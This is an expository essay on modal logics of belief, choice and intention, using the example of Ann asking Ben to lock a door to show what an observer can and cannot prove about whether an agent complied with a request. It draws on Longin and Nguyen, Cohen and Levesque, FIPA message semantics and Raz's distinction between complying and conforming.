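# Proving that an agent complied with a request: belief, intention, delegation and trust in formal logic

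## What the observer wants to prove, and the logic used to prove it

Logics of belief, intention and action are formal languages for describing what an agent takes to be true, what it has decided to pursue, what it does and what results. Philosophers and computer scientists use them to describe both people and programs. Someone can use such a language to write the claim that an agent complied with a request as a formula, and others can then ask whether it follows from the evidence. But compliance can depend on what the agent believed and intended, which nobody else can see.

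Suppose Ann asks Ben to lock the laboratory door, and he turns the key and locks it. A third party, the observer, sees only this. What can the observer prove about Ben?

The observer's evidence proves only that Ben was able to turn the key, since he turned it, and that the result Ann wanted came about. This is the weakest of several grades of compliance. The most demanding is that Ben locked the door because Ann asked him to. Every grade above the weakest requires facts about Ben himself. He may lock up at six every evening and never have heard Ann. Or he may have heard her, thought a colleague had already locked up, and turned the key to get back in for his coat. If the lock is awkward enough that he could lock the door while trying to unlock it, this second explanation also fits everything the observer saw.

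Longin and Nguyen's *Delegation as a communicative act* gives a logic for expressing these differences. They argue that the analysis has to begin with agents' internal states, because observable social facts, such as commitments and permissions, are public expressions of those states. They acknowledge a long-standing opposing view that theories of interacting agents should deal only with what outsiders can observe. Four of their operators matter here: Bel (believes), Choice (has as a chosen goal), Do (is about to do, with a given result) and After (what would hold after an action).

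### Formulas, worlds and belief

A formula is a sentence in an artificial language with fixed rules for building sentences. The smallest formulas, called atoms, stand for plain statements. For example, *locked* can stand for "the door is locked" and *asked* for "Ann has asked Ben to lock it". The connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and → ("if … then") build longer formulas from shorter ones. Anyone who knows which atoms are true can work out whether any formula built this way is true.

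That stops working with belief, because the state of the door does not settle whether Ben believes it is locked. The standard remedy, which van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, explain from the beginning, is to consider several situations at once. A possible-worlds model (also called a Kripke model) has three ingredients: a set of situations, called worlds; a record of which atoms are true in each; and, for each agent, arrows from worlds to worlds. An arrow of Ben's from $w$ to $w'$ means that when Ben is in $w$, nothing he believes rules out that he is in $w'$. Ben believes a formula if it is true in every world his arrows lead to. Writing $B_i(w)$ for the set of worlds that agent $i$'s belief arrows reach from $w$, the truth condition is

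$$M,w \models \mathsf{Bel}_i\,\varphi \quad\text{iff}\quad M,w' \models \varphi \text{ for every } w' \in B_i(w).$$

The left side reads "in model $M$, at world $w$, it is true that $i$ believes $\varphi$". The letter $\varphi$ can be any formula, including one about somebody's beliefs. "Iff" means "if and only if".

Here is Ben in the coat story, at the moment before he turns the key. The arrows are his belief arrows.

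```
w1: not locked  ------>  w2: locked ---.
(actual world)               ^         |
                             '---------'
```

Ben's only arrow out of $w_1$ leads to $w_2$, where the door is locked. So $\mathsf{Bel}_{\text{Ben}}\,locked$ is true at $w_1$ even though *locked* is false there, which means Ben has a false belief. If his arrows ran from each world to both worlds, he would have no opinion, because he would believe neither *locked* nor ¬*locked*.

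An arrangement of arrows must meet certain conditions to count as belief. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) lists the three usual ones, and Ben's picture meets them all. Every world must have at least one arrow leaving it (seriality), which keeps an agent from believing a contradiction. If arrows run from $w$ to $u$ and from $u$ to $v$, one must also run from $w$ to $v$ (transitivity), so an agent who believes something also believes that he believes it. If arrows run from $w$ to both $u$ and $v$, one must also run from $u$ to $v$ (the Euclidean condition), so an agent who lacks a belief believes that he lacks it.

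None of the three requires an arrow from a world to itself, so belief can be false. Knowledge does require one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives an example in which Zoe can hear the yard but not see it. A hen in the yard clucks all the time, and the dog, if there is one, never barks. Zoe cannot tell a yard with only a hen from a yard with a hen and a dog, so she does not know whether there is a dog. She does know that there is a hen, because there is one in both of the worlds she cannot tell apart. She can never rule out the world she is actually in, so whatever she knows must be true there. This means that "if $i$ knows $\varphi$, then $\varphi$" always holds, which logicians call axiom T. The same principle fails for belief, and Ben at $w_1$ is a counterexample. The observer needs belief, the weaker notion, because people act on their mistakes as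 readily as on what they know.

### Chosen goals and actions

Choice works the same way with a different set of arrows. $C_i(w)$ is the set of worlds compatible with what agent $i$ has decided to pursue at $w$:

$$M,w \models \mathsf{Choice}_i\,\varphi \quad\text{iff}\quad M,w' \models \varphi \text{ for every } w' \in C_i(w).$$

An agent $i$ has the chosen goal that $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ is true in all the worlds that fit $i$'s choices. These are goals the agent has settled on, not everything it would like. Longin and Nguyen also require at least one world to fit both the agent's choices and its beliefs, so an agent cannot have a chosen goal that it believes to be false.

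Actions need two relations, because what an action could lead to is one matter and what is in fact about to happen is another. For an action $\alpha$ by agent $i$, the set $A_{i:\alpha}(w)$ contains every world the action might lead to from $w$. The set $D_{i:\alpha}(w)$ contains the one world that actually comes next if $i$ is about to do $\alpha$, and it is empty if $i$ is not. The truth conditions are

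$$M,w \models \mathsf{After}_{i:\alpha}\,\varphi \quad\text{iff}\quad M,w' \models \varphi \text{ for every } w' \in A_{i:\alpha}(w),$$

$$M,w \models \mathsf{Do}_{i:\alpha}\,\varphi \quad\text{iff}\quad M,w' \models \varphi \text{ for some } w' \in D_{i:\alpha}(w).$$

$\mathsf{After}_{\text{Ben:turn}}\,locked$ means that if Ben turned the key, the door would be locked immediately afterwards, however the turning went. $\mathsf{Do}_{\text{Ben:turn}}\,locked$ means that Ben is going to turn the key and the door will be locked once he has.

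The condition for Do uses "some", while the conditions for the other three operators use "every". This matters when, for example, Ben has no key. No world can then result from his turning it, so $A_{\text{Ben:turn}}(w)$ is empty, and any statement about every world in an empty set is automatically true. "After Ben turns the key the door is locked" and "after Ben turns the key the door is not locked" are therefore both true. Longin and Nguyen use this property to define "Ben can turn the key" as $\neg\mathsf{After}_{\text{Ben:turn}}\bot$, where $\bot$ is a formula false in every world. A Do statement can't be true in this way, because it requires a next world that Ben's action actually brings about.

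Conversely, if a worn lock's bolt catches on some turns and slips on others, After *locked* is false, but Do *locked* is still true if the bolt catches this time. An observer who finds the door locked has excellent evidence for Do but little for After.

Do looks forward only. The logic has no operator for the past, so an observer who arrives once the door is locked has to evaluate the formulas at the earlier world, the one in which Ben is about to turn the key. (A closely related logic, which Bonnefon, Longin and Nguyen (2009), in *A Logical Framework for Trust-Related Emotions*, use for other purposes, does have a "has done" operator, meaning that at the previous instant the agent was about to act.)

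For the same reason, a goal about an action's result needs Do inside Choice. The formula $\mathsf{Choice}_{\text{Ben}}\,\mathsf{Do}_{\text{Ben:turn}}\,locked$ means that Ben wants to turn the key and have the door locked as a result. The shorter formula $\mathsf{Choice}_{\text{Ben}}\,locked$ is about the door before the key has moved, which is not what Ann asked about.

### Proofs and countermodels

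An axiom is a formula, or a pattern for formulas, that one may write down without justification. A rule lets one derive a new formula from those already written down. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. It proves the last formula in the list. The following four lines, adapted from a longer derivation by van Ditmarsch and colleagues, prove that if Ben believes that the door is locked and that Ann asked, then he believes that the door is locked.

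| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(locked \wedge asked) \to locked$ | true by the meaning of "and" and "if" |
| 2 | $\mathsf{Bel}_{\text{Ben}}((locked \wedge asked) \to locked)$ | from line 1, by the rule of necessitation: agents believe whatever the axioms prove |
| 3 | $\mathsf{Bel}_{\text{Ben}}((locked \wedge asked) \to locked) \to (\mathsf{Bel}_{\text{Ben}}(locked \wedge asked) \to \mathsf{Bel}_{\text{Ben}}\,locked)$ | axiom K: agents draw the consequences of their beliefs |
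| 4 | $\mathsf{Bel}_{\text{Ben}}(locked \wedge asked) \to \mathsf{Bel}_{\text{Ben}}\,locked$ | from lines 2 and 3, by modus ponens: from $\varphi$ and $\varphi \to \psi$, infer $\psi$ |

The conclusion is unsurprising, but the proof is written this way so that a reader can check every line without understanding anything about doors or Ben.

The necessitation rule on line 2 applies only to formulas that the axioms prove. The observer cannot use it to infer "Ben believes the door is locked" from "the door is locked", which is a fact about one evening in one laboratory. The observer must instead enter facts of the case as premises, to the left of an arrow. Together with axiom K, the rule also makes every agent a perfect reasoner. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out that someone who knows today's date and the rules of the calendar would then know what day of the week 26 July 5018 falls on.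 This idealisation does little harm in a case with one door and one key, but it would do more if Ann had handed Ben a forty-page contract.

Now for what the observer would like to prove: given the request and the locking, Ben meant to lock the door. As a formula,

$$(asked \wedge \mathsf{Do}_{\text{Ben:turn}}\,locked) \to \mathsf{Choice}_{\text{Ben}}\,\mathsf{Do}_{\text{Ben:turn}}\,locked.$$

No proof of this exists, and the coat story shows why. Suppose each turn of the key moves the bolt to its other position, so that one turn locks an unlocked door and unlocks a locked one. The two worlds from before, with the rest of the model filled in, look like this:

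| | $w_1$ (actual) | $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| True atoms | *asked* | *asked*, *locked* |
| Next world when Ben turns the key | $w_2$ | $w_1$ |
| Worlds that fit Ben's beliefs | $w_2$ | $w_2$ |
| Worlds that fit Ben's choices | $w_2$ | $w_2$ |

At $w_1$ Ann has asked, Ben is about to turn the key, and the door will be locked once he has turned it, so both premises are true. The conclusion depends on what turning the key does in $w_2$, the one world that fits Ben's choices. There it leads to $w_1$, where the door is unlocked, so Ben's chosen goal is to unlock the door and the conclusion is false. A model like this, with true premises and a false conclusion, is a countermodel. It meets all the conditions that Longin and Nguyen impose. (Ann does nothing in either world, and her arrows, like those of the logic's separate operator for obligation, can run from each world to itself.) One of those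 conditions links choosing to doing, so that nobody in this logic turns a key without choosing to turn it. The observer can therefore prove that Ben meant to turn the key, but not that he meant to lock the door.

If Ben's belief and choice arrows instead ran from each world to itself, he would be right about the door and would want it locked. The conclusion would then be true at $w_1$, although the observer would have seen the same things.

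Longin and Nguyen's axioms are sound, meaning that every formula provable from them is true at every world of every model that meets the conditions. One countermodel, in which a formula is false at some world, therefore shows that the formula has no proof. The axioms are also complete, so any formula true at every world of all those models has a proof. If the observer's formula has no proof, then it has a countermodel, which describes a situation involving Ben that is consistent with the premises.

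### Proving a formula and checking it on a model

A proof from axioms covers every model of those axioms. Often one cares about only a single system, and can use model checking instead. *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2015) describes both methods. To prove a property, one writes down axioms for the system and formulas for its starting conditions, then tries to derive the property from them. Model checking involves building a model of the system and computing whether the formula for the property is true in it.

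Their examples include trains that share a tunnel controlled by a traffic signal. One property to check is that whenever train 1 is in the tunnel, it knows that train 2 is not. Train 1 "knows" this if train 2 is outside the tunnel in every reachable state of the whole system in which train 1's own local state is the same. The property holds, and a search through the states is enough to establish it, without any axioms about trains.

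The search is mechanical. To check $\mathsf{Bel}_{\text{Ben}}\,locked$ on the two-world model, an algorithm first marks the worlds where *locked* is true, which gives $w_2$. It then marks with $\mathsf{Bel}_{\text{Ben}}\,locked$ each world whose belief arrows all end at worlds marked *locked*, which gives both worlds. Longer formulas take more rounds of marking, but van Ditmarsch and colleagues show that the work grows only polynomially with the size of the formula and the model. They warn that the model itself can be large, since $n$ atoms can require $2^n$ worlds. Deciding whether a formula is true in all models is harder in general, and Lomuscio and Penczek give the complexity of these logics as one reason why theorem proving was never widely adopted for verifying knowledge in concrete systems.

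Model checking is harder for the observer, though, because it needs a model that includes Ben's arrows. The designer of the railway can read the trains' arrows off the design, but the observer doesn't know Ben's. The observer can assume some arrows and check the formula on the resulting model, or state premises about what Ben believed and wanted and try to derive compliance from them. Either way, the observer must base the assumptions about Ben on something other than the turn of the key.

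## What it takes to comply with a request

How much the observer has to assume about Ben depends on the grade of compliance in question. No single author sets out a scale of grades, so the five below arrange distinctions that philosophers and computer scientists drew separately for their own purposes. The principal makes the request, and the agent receives it. Each grade also requires everything in the rows above it. The formulas come from Longin and Nguyen's logic and describe the moment just before Ben acts. The symbol ⊤ stands for a formula true in every world, so $\mathsf{Do}_{\text{Ben:turn}}\top$ means only that Ben is about to turn the key.

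| Grade | What it requires | Formula | A story that gets this far and no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The requested result comes about | *locked* is true afterwards | The night porter locks the door before Ben gets there |
| 2 | The agent did the act that produced it | $\mathsf{Do}_{\text{Ben:turn}}\,locked$ | Ben's sleeve catches on the key and turns it |
| 3 | The agent chose the act | $\mathsf{Choice}_{\text{Ben}}\,\mathsf{Do}_{\text{Ben:turn}}\top$ | Ben thinks the door is already locked and turns the key to get his coat |
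| 4 | The agent chose the act so that the result would hold | $\mathsf{Choice}_{\text{Ben}}\,\mathsf{Do}_{\text{Ben:turn}}\,locked$ | Ben locks up at six every evening and never heard Ann |
| 5 | The agent did so because it believed the principal had asked | $\mathsf{Bel}_{\text{Ben}}\,asked$, and more | Ben hears Ann and locks the door for that reason |

In Longin and Nguyen's logic, agents act only by choice, so the sleeve story can't happen, and seeing Ben lock the door is enough to prove the first three grades. Real people sometimes do things by accident, so outside the logic the observer has to assume, usually safely, that Ben chose to turn the key.

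The last row has no complete formula because the logic has no operator for "because". Adding $\mathsf{Bel}_{\text{Ben}}\,asked$ to the other formulas isn't enough. Suppose Ben hears Ann at five, thinks "I always do that", and locks up at six as usual. He believes she asked and he means to lock the door, but not because she asked. Requiring that Ben would have left the door unlocked if he hadn't believed she asked would rule out too much. If he gets up at ten to six to lock the door because Ann asked, he complies, even though he might have locked it at six out of habit without her request.

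### Where the distinctions come from

The philosopher John Searle classifies beliefs, utterances and other states partly by their direction of fit. According to the university lecture notes *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, he holds that a belief or statement is supposed to match the world, whereas the world is supposed to come to match an order, an intention or a promise. He borrows an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes, so that they leave the shop with identical lists. If both lists included butter but the man had forgotten to take any, he would have needed to go back for it, whereas the detective would only have needed to cross it out.

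So a request succeeds, at a minimum, when the world comes to match it. Searle adds that a request must be for a future act of the hearer. On that view, the content of Ann's request is that Ben will lock the door, and the porter can't satisfy it for him. Searle also holds that the conditions of success for some mental states include causation. An intention, for example, succeeds only if it brings about the act. Applying the same idea to requests gives grade 5, where Ann's request succeeds in full only if it was part of the reason Ben locked the door.

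The philosopher Charles Hamblin made a related distinction in 1987, which Singh (1994), in *Communications*, took up for messages between software agents. Hamblin separated the *extensional* satisfaction of an imperative, which allows for accidental success, from its *whole-hearted* satisfaction, which does not. He wanted to work out when people ought to issue which imperatives. Singh wanted a truth condition, and for directives (the class that includes requests, commands and advice) he gave this one:

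$$M \models_{S,t} \mathsf{W}(comm(x,y,\langle directive,p\rangle)) \quad\text{iff}$$
$$\exists t_e:\ [S;t,t_e]\in[\![\textit{says-to}(x,y,\langle directive,p\rangle)]\!]^x \ \text{ and }\ M\models_{S,t_e}(y\,\mathsf{K_h}\,p\wedge y\,\mathsf{I}\,p)\,\mathsf{U}\,p.$$

$\mathsf{W}$ stands for whole-hearted satisfaction, $S$ is one possible course of events, and the sender $x$ speaks to the receiver $y$ from time $t$ to time $t_e$. The second line requires that $x$ finishes speaking, that $p$ is true at some point afterwards, and that until then ($\mathsf{U}$) $y$ continuously knows how to achieve $p$ ($\mathsf{K_h}$) and intends to ($\mathsf{I}$).

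The coat story fails this test, because Ben never intends the door to be locked. Singh deliberately does not require the result to come from the receiver's own actions, because he thought this requirement unimportant and likely to cause trouble over when an agent counts as having performed an action. So if the porter locks the door while Ben is on his way there with the key, Ann's request is still whole-heartedly satisfied. But if Ben says no, then relents ten minutes later and locks the door because Ann asked, he fails the condition, since for ten minutes he had no such intention. Singh's condition does not fit anywhere on the five-grade scale, because it requires Ben to intend to lock the door without requiring him to lock it, and no grade allows that combination.

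Grade 5 draws most on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who distinguished complying with a reason from merely conforming to it. *The Methods of Normativity* (Hass 2017) explains that people comply with a reason when they do what it requires *for that reason*, and conform when they do the same thing for some other reason or by accident. Hass gives the example of a driver who stops at a red light because a passenger asked him to. The driver has complied with the passenger's wish but only conformed to the law. If he had stopped because the law required it, the reverse would be true.

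Raz's "comply" is much narrower than the everyday word. Ben conforms but does not comply when his sleeve catches the key, when he wants his coat, or when he locks up out of habit.

Grade 5 refers to what Ben believed, rather than to the request itself, because, as Raz allows in *Reasons*, someone can act for the reason that something is so even when it isn't. If Ann said "look at the door" and Ben heard "lock the door", he locks it because he believes she asked him to, but he can't have complied with a request to lock it because she didn't make one. The observer therefore needs to show both that Ann asked and that Ben believed it. Even that may not be enough. Suppose Ben misses what Ann says today but finds a note she left last week and takes it for a new one. He correctly believes that she has asked him today, and he locks the door for that reason, but today's request had no effect on him.

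### What makes something a request

So far *asked* has been an atom, as plain a fact as *locked*. But whether Ann has made a request depends partly on her own attitudes. Cohen and Levesque, in *Speech Acts and Rationality* (1985), tried to derive the conditions for requesting from general principles of rational action, where other researchers had simply stipulated them. Their derivation uses four notions:

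- A **persistent goal** is one that an agent won't give up until it thinks it has achieved the goal or can't achieve it.
- An agent is **sincere** about a statement if, whenever it wants someone to believe the statement, it wants them to *know* it, which requires the statement to be true.
- An agent is **competent** about a result if it is right whenever it believes that an action will produce that result.
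- An agent is **helpful** to another if it takes on, as a persistent goal, any act it believes the other wants it to do, provided this doesn't conflict with its own goals.

Suppose Ann says "Lock the door", and she and Ben both know that he is listening. Ben takes a claim as common ground if he believes that he and Ann mutually believe it.

1. Ben takes it as common ground that Ann wants him to *think* she wants him to adopt locking the door as a persistent goal. This is Cohen and Levesque's basic assumption about imperatives.
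2. If he also takes her sincerity as common ground, he can drop a layer: Ann really does want him to adopt the goal.
3. Agents are always competent about performing their own acts. One with a persistent goal of performing an act will therefore eventually perform it or conclude that it is impossible, and Cohen and Levesque assume that no act is ruled out forever. So it is common ground that Ann wants Ben to lock the door at some point.
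4. If Ben is helpful to Ann and has no objection, he adopts the goal.
5. By the reasoning in step 3, he eventually locks the door.

Cohen and Levesque define the request by the first three steps only. Ann has made her request once she and Ben share an understanding of what she wants, and at that point Ben hasn't adopted any goal. Whether he does depends on how helpful he is, which Ann's words can't determine.

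Cohen and Levesque use this argument to derive several conditions that Searle had listed for requesting. These are that the speaker asks for a future act, the hearer is able to do it and the speaker thinks so, the speaker sincerely wants it done, and it is not obvious that the hearer was going to do it anyway. The sincerity condition separates real requests from sentences that only look like them. If someone says "go jump in the lake" when both know the lake is freezing, neither can think the speaker wants the hearer to jump in, and the argument stops at step 2. An observer therefore can't conclude *asked* from an imperative alone in the record of what Ann said.

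The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body for software agents, wrote similar conditions into its language for messages. FIPA (2002) defines a request from agent $i$ that agent $j$ do action $a$ as follows:

$$\langle i, request(j,a)\rangle$$
$$\text{FP: } FP(a)[i\backslash j]\ \wedge\ B_i\,Agent(j,a)\ \wedge\ \neg B_i\, I_j\, Done(a)$$
$$\text{RE: } Done(a)$$

FP stands for feasibility preconditions, which must hold when $i$ sends the message. The first part covers the preconditions of $a$ that concern $i$'s own attitudes. The second is that $i$ believes $j$ is the one who would perform $a$. The third is that $i$ doesn't already believe that $j$ intends to perform $a$, which closely resembles Searle's "not going to do it anyway" condition. RE stands for the rational effect, the outcome for which a rational sender would send such a message. Here, the rational effect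 is that $a$ has been done. Since $j$ performs $a$, an observer who judges the request by its rational effect is applying grade 2.

All these preconditions concern the sender. FIPA states that the receiver is "free to ignore" a request, and gives an example in which Harry asks Sally whether it is raining. Harry may assume that Sally now knows what he wants, but not that she will tell him, because she is independent and may be busy. If the receiver accepts the request, it can send a separate *agree* message to inform the sender that it intends to do the action.

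The matching *refuse* message has an odd feature. Its formula requires the refusing agent to believe that the action is *not feasible*. Read literally, a Ben who could lock the door but would rather not has no honest way to send it. (The standard leaves open how anyone would test that an agent really has the attitudes its messages imply.)

### Hard cases

Whether Ben's habit of locking up at six is a case of grade 4 depends on whether Ann knows about it. If they both know, her words weren't a proper request under Searle's condition, so Ben has nothing to comply with. Perhaps she was reassuring herself. If she doesn't know, she has made a real request, and Ben has done what she wanted for his own reasons.

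The habit might also have started with a request. Suppose Ann asked Ben three years ago to lock up every evening, and he no longer thinks about it. Raz (2008), in *Reason, Reasons and Normativity*, notes that with experience people respond to reasons instinctively, relying on past reflection, while their rational powers remain ready to correct mistakes. Ben could therefore still be responding to Ann's request when he locks up without thinking. To tell, the observer would need to find out whether he would stop if Ann withdrew the request, and watching him on an ordinary evening wouldn't show that.

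Ben is harder to grade when he does exactly what Ann said but defeats her purpose. Suppose she wants nobody to get into the laboratory overnight, and Ben locks the door because she asked but leaves the key in the outside of the lock. He reaches grade 5 in the table, because the result there is *locked*. If the observer writes the request as *nobody can get in*, he doesn't even reach grade 1. The results differ only because the request is written differently, and information about Ben's motives can't settle which version Ann was asking for.

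Cohen and Levesque's notion of helpfulness rules out some of this behaviour. It covers every act that Ben believes Ann wants him to do, so if he knows she would want him to take the key away, a helpful Ben takes it. But it doesn't cover acts she wants him to refrain from, so Ben could lock the door at six, unlock it at five past, and still count as helpful.

A request can be conditional, as when Ann asks Ben to lock the door once the last student has left. Khan and Lespérance (2006), in *On the Semantics of Conditional Commitment*, found that existing definitions of a conditional intention failed in one of two ways. Some amounted to intending that *either the condition never comes true or the action follows it*. Ben could fulfil that intention by keeping a student there all night. Similarly, in their example, an online seller who intends to ship goods when the buyer pays might block the payment.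 Other definitions amounted to intending that *the condition comes true and then the action follows*, which would give Ben a reason to throw the students out. A seller who intends to replace a faulty product when the buyer returns it might then ship a faulty product to begin with. They put FIPA's conditional request in this second group.

Their solution keeps the "either … or" version and adds a restriction. Leaving out the labels for agents and times, an agent conditionally intends $\psi$ on condition $\varphi$ when

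$$\mathsf{Int}\Big(\big([\neg\varphi\ \mathsf{Until}\ (\varphi\wedge\psi)]\vee\neg\Diamond\varphi\big)\ \wedge\ \Box\big(\mathsf{Int}\,\Box\neg\varphi\to\mathsf{Know}\,\mathsf{A}\Box\neg\varphi\big)\Big).$$

The symbol ◇ means "at some point from now on", □ means "at every point from now on", and $\mathsf{A}\Box$ means "at every point in every possible future". In the case of the door, Ben intends that either the last student never leaves or he locks up as soon as the last student leaves. He also intends never to aim at keeping a student there, unless he already knows that the last student can't leave. He can therefore no longer stall the student. He also has no reason to throw anyone out, because the request requires nothing of him if the students stay.

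Khan and Lespérance prove that once an agent with a conditional intention knows the condition is true, it has an ordinary intention to act. They also prove that a conditional request produces such a conditional intention, but only if the receiver is willing to serve the requester in this matter and doesn't already intend the opposite. As in Cohen and Levesque's work, the request itself doesn't create this willingness.

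They acknowledge that a loophole remains, since an agent can have the conditional intention and also intend not to find out whether the condition holds. Ben could shut himself in his office and never learn that the students have gone. FIPA's version has a similar gap. Under the accompanying text, the receiver should either refuse or arrange for the action to happen when the condition comes true. The formula doesn't include this duty, and the text doesn't specify how often the receiver should check the condition.

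If the students do stay all night, Ben correctly does nothing. He would also do nothing if he had forgotten the whole conversation, and the observer can't tell the two cases apart. The five grades don't help, because there is no act to grade. The observer would have to ask directly whether Ben had the conditional intention.

Finally, Ben may try and fail. He hears Ann and turns the key in order to lock the door, but the worn bolt slips. The formula $\mathsf{Choice}_{\text{Ben}}\,\mathsf{Do}_{\text{Ben:turn}}\,locked$ is then true, but $\mathsf{Do}_{\text{Ben:turn}}\,locked$ is false. Because the grades are cumulative, he reaches none of them and ranks lower than if he had locked the door with his sleeve. This ranking is right as a measure of whether Ann's request was fulfilled, but plainly wrong as a measure of Ben's willingness.

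An agent with a persistent goal keeps trying until it thinks it has succeeded or can't succeed. If Ben notices that the bolt has slipped, knows he could try again and walks off anyway, he didn't have that goal. The observer couldn't have learned this if the bolt had caught the first time.

### Whether the reason matters

On one view, all that matters is that the door Ann wanted locked is locked. Raz often took this view. In a 1990 postscript, which Hass quotes, he asked whether there is anything wrong with mere conformity, and wrote that, special circumstances aside, "what matters is conformity with reason". On this view, reasons are like a Michelin guide to Paris, which people may use but don't have to. Raz later argued that automatic processes are often better than reasoning at getting people to do what they have reason to do. If Ben locks up by habit, he may well leave the door unlocked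 less often than if he has to remember what Ann said.

Hass goes further and argues that compliance in Raz's sense is unworkable. It requires people to separate one set of reasons from all the others and act on that set alone. He draws on the philosophy of art and on neuroscience to argue that nobody can do this. If he is right, an observer who tries to prove that Ben acted *only* on Ann's request is trying to prove something false. But Grade 5 requires only that the request moved Ben, and he may have had other reasons as well.

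The opposing argument starts from the idea that reasons are supposed to guide people. Someone who praises a poem to impress friends may say all the right things about it without being influenced by its merits. Hass also reads Raz as making an exception for mandatory norms, such as legal rules. According to Raz, these come with *exclusionary* reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. If a rule excludes enough of the other reasons for doing what it requires, the only one left to act on is the rule itself. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, replies that deliberation never needs exclusionary reasons. This dispute matters more for orders than for requests. Ann's request leaves Ben free to say no, so it is hard to see why it would forbid him to lock the door for his own reasons.

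Acting because someone asked can even mean failing to comply. Hass mentions a promise to look after someone *out of love*. A person who looks after them because of the promise doesn't keep it. Similarly, if Ann asks Ben to come to her party only if he wants to, and he comes purely because she asked, he hasn't done what she asked.

For a request like Ann's, the better argument for grade 5 is that she may want to know whether asking Ben has any effect, which the locked door alone doesn't show. Tonight it makes no difference to her whether he locked it because she asked or because it was six o'clock. But tomorrow she may need it locked at four. If he acted on her request, she has some reason to expect that asking again will work, whereas if he acted on habit, he may leave the door unlocked until six.

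## How belief and intention are defined, and how they are tied to action

To put Ben at grade 3 or above, the observer has to attribute a chosen goal or a belief to him. The axioms of the logic determine what else follows from that attribution. For example, if Ben has chosen to lock the door, they determine whether he must also believe that he can and whether he is about to do it. Most logics of agents share the same axioms for belief, but their axioms for intention differ considerably.

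### Axioms for belief and choice

Logicians call the standard logic of belief KD45, after its four axioms. D, 4 and 5 correspond to the three conditions on belief arrows.

| Axiom | Formula | Applied to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| K | $\mathsf{Bel}(\varphi\to\psi)\to(\mathsf{Bel}\,\varphi\to\mathsf{Bel}\,\psi)$ | If he believes that the door is locked, and that a locked door keeps Cara out, he believes that Cara is kept out |
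| D | $\mathsf{Bel}\,\varphi\to\neg\mathsf{Bel}\,\neg\varphi$ | If he believes the door is locked, he doesn't also believe it is unlocked |
| 4 | $\mathsf{Bel}\,\varphi\to\mathsf{Bel}\,\mathsf{Bel}\,\varphi$ | If he believes the door is locked, he believes that he believes it |
| 5 | $\neg\mathsf{Bel}\,\varphi\to\mathsf{Bel}\,\neg\mathsf{Bel}\,\varphi$ | If he has no such belief, he believes that he has none |

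Longin and Nguyen use only axioms K and D for Choice, so Ben chooses whatever follows from his choices, and his chosen goals are consistent. They add two axioms that connect Choice to belief. If Ben has chosen something, he believes he has chosen it, and if he hasn't, he believes he hasn't.

Under these two axioms, Ben can't be wrong about his own choices. If he believed he had chosen to lock the door when he hadn't, he would also believe that he hadn't chosen it, and D rules out holding both beliefs. So if Ben honestly tells the observer what he has decided to do, he must be right, whereas real people can be mistaken about their own decisions.

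Axiom K and the rule of necessitation also imply that Ben believes everything that follows logically from his beliefs, a problem known as logical omniscience. Suppose Ann leaves a page of rules about who locks up when, and the rules together imply that tonight is Ben's turn. In the logic, Ben believes it is his turn as soon as he believes the rules. A real Ben might read the page, fail to work out that it is his turn, and go home in good faith. An observer who relied on the axioms would conclude that he believed it was his turn and left anyway.

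Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, accept the same drawback for goals and intentions. Their agents intend every logical truth, so Ben intends that the door either is or isn't locked. They note that giving up axiom K and the accompanying rule would partly solve this problem, but they keep the traditional semantics.

### Intentions that last

The formula for grade 4 is also Longin and Nguyen's definition of intending to do something in order to bring about a result. This definition covers only the action Ben is about to perform. If Ann asks at five for the door to be locked at six, the observer may also want to know what Ben intends in the meantime.

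The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions are more than strong desires because they involve commitment. People don't have time to work out the best course of action at every moment, so they settle on a plan, fill in the details later and don't reconsider it without a reason. His work led to the BDI logics, named after belief, desire and intention.

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, define intention by the conditions under which an agent can drop its goals. Meyer and colleagues give their definition in a slightly simplified form:

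$$\mathsf{AGoal}_i\,\varphi \;=\; \mathsf{Pref}_i\,\Diamond\varphi \wedge \mathsf{Bel}_i\,\neg\varphi$$

$$\mathsf{PGoal}_i\,\varphi \;=\; \mathsf{AGoal}_i\,\varphi \wedge \big(\mathsf{AGoal}_i\,\varphi\ \,\mathsf{U}\,\ (\mathsf{Bel}_i\,\varphi \vee \mathsf{Bel}_i\,\Box\neg\varphi)\big)$$

$$\mathsf{Intend}_i\,\varphi \;=\; \mathsf{PGoal}_i\,\varphi \wedge \mathsf{Bel}_i\,\Diamond\,\exists\alpha\,\mathsf{Happ}_{i:\alpha}\,\varphi$$

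Pref is a kind of choice restricted to the futures the agent thinks possible, and $\mathsf{Happ}_{i:\alpha}\,\varphi$ means that $i$ is about to do $\alpha$ and $\varphi$ will be true afterwards. Ben has the *achievement goal* that the door be locked if he prefers that it be locked at some point and believes it is unlocked now. The second line defines the *persistent goal* from their account of requests, which Ben keeps until he believes it has been achieved or cannot be. He *intends* that the door be locked if he also believes he will lock it by some action of his own.

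An observer who attributes this intention to Ben must therefore attribute to him the belief that the door is unlocked. This correctly excludes the case where Ben wants his coat, but it also excludes the case where he isn't sure about the door and goes to make certain, which seems wrong. Meyer and colleagues describe a variant by Herzig and Longin that allows for this uncertainty. Ben only has to lack the belief that the door is locked, and his goal is to come to believe that it is. The variant does worse if Ben presses a remote locking button and expects never to find out whether it worked. Under its definition, he can't have the goal of locking the door, although that is plainly why he pressed the button.

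Cohen and Levesque's full definition also has an escape clause, which lets the agent give up the goal under a further condition $\chi$. In an example from Meyer and colleagues, a student without a key plans to climb the dormitory wall, but somebody else opens the door. She drops the goal of climbing the wall, though she has neither achieved it nor found it impossible.

For a request, the natural choice of $\chi$ is "Ben believes Ann no longer wants the door locked". This links Ben's goal to Ann's request but doesn't express grade 5, because the clause only *allows* him to give up the goal when he believes she has changed her mind. A Ben who would lock the door at six whatever Ann wanted also satisfies the formula, because he keeps the goal until he believes the door is locked.

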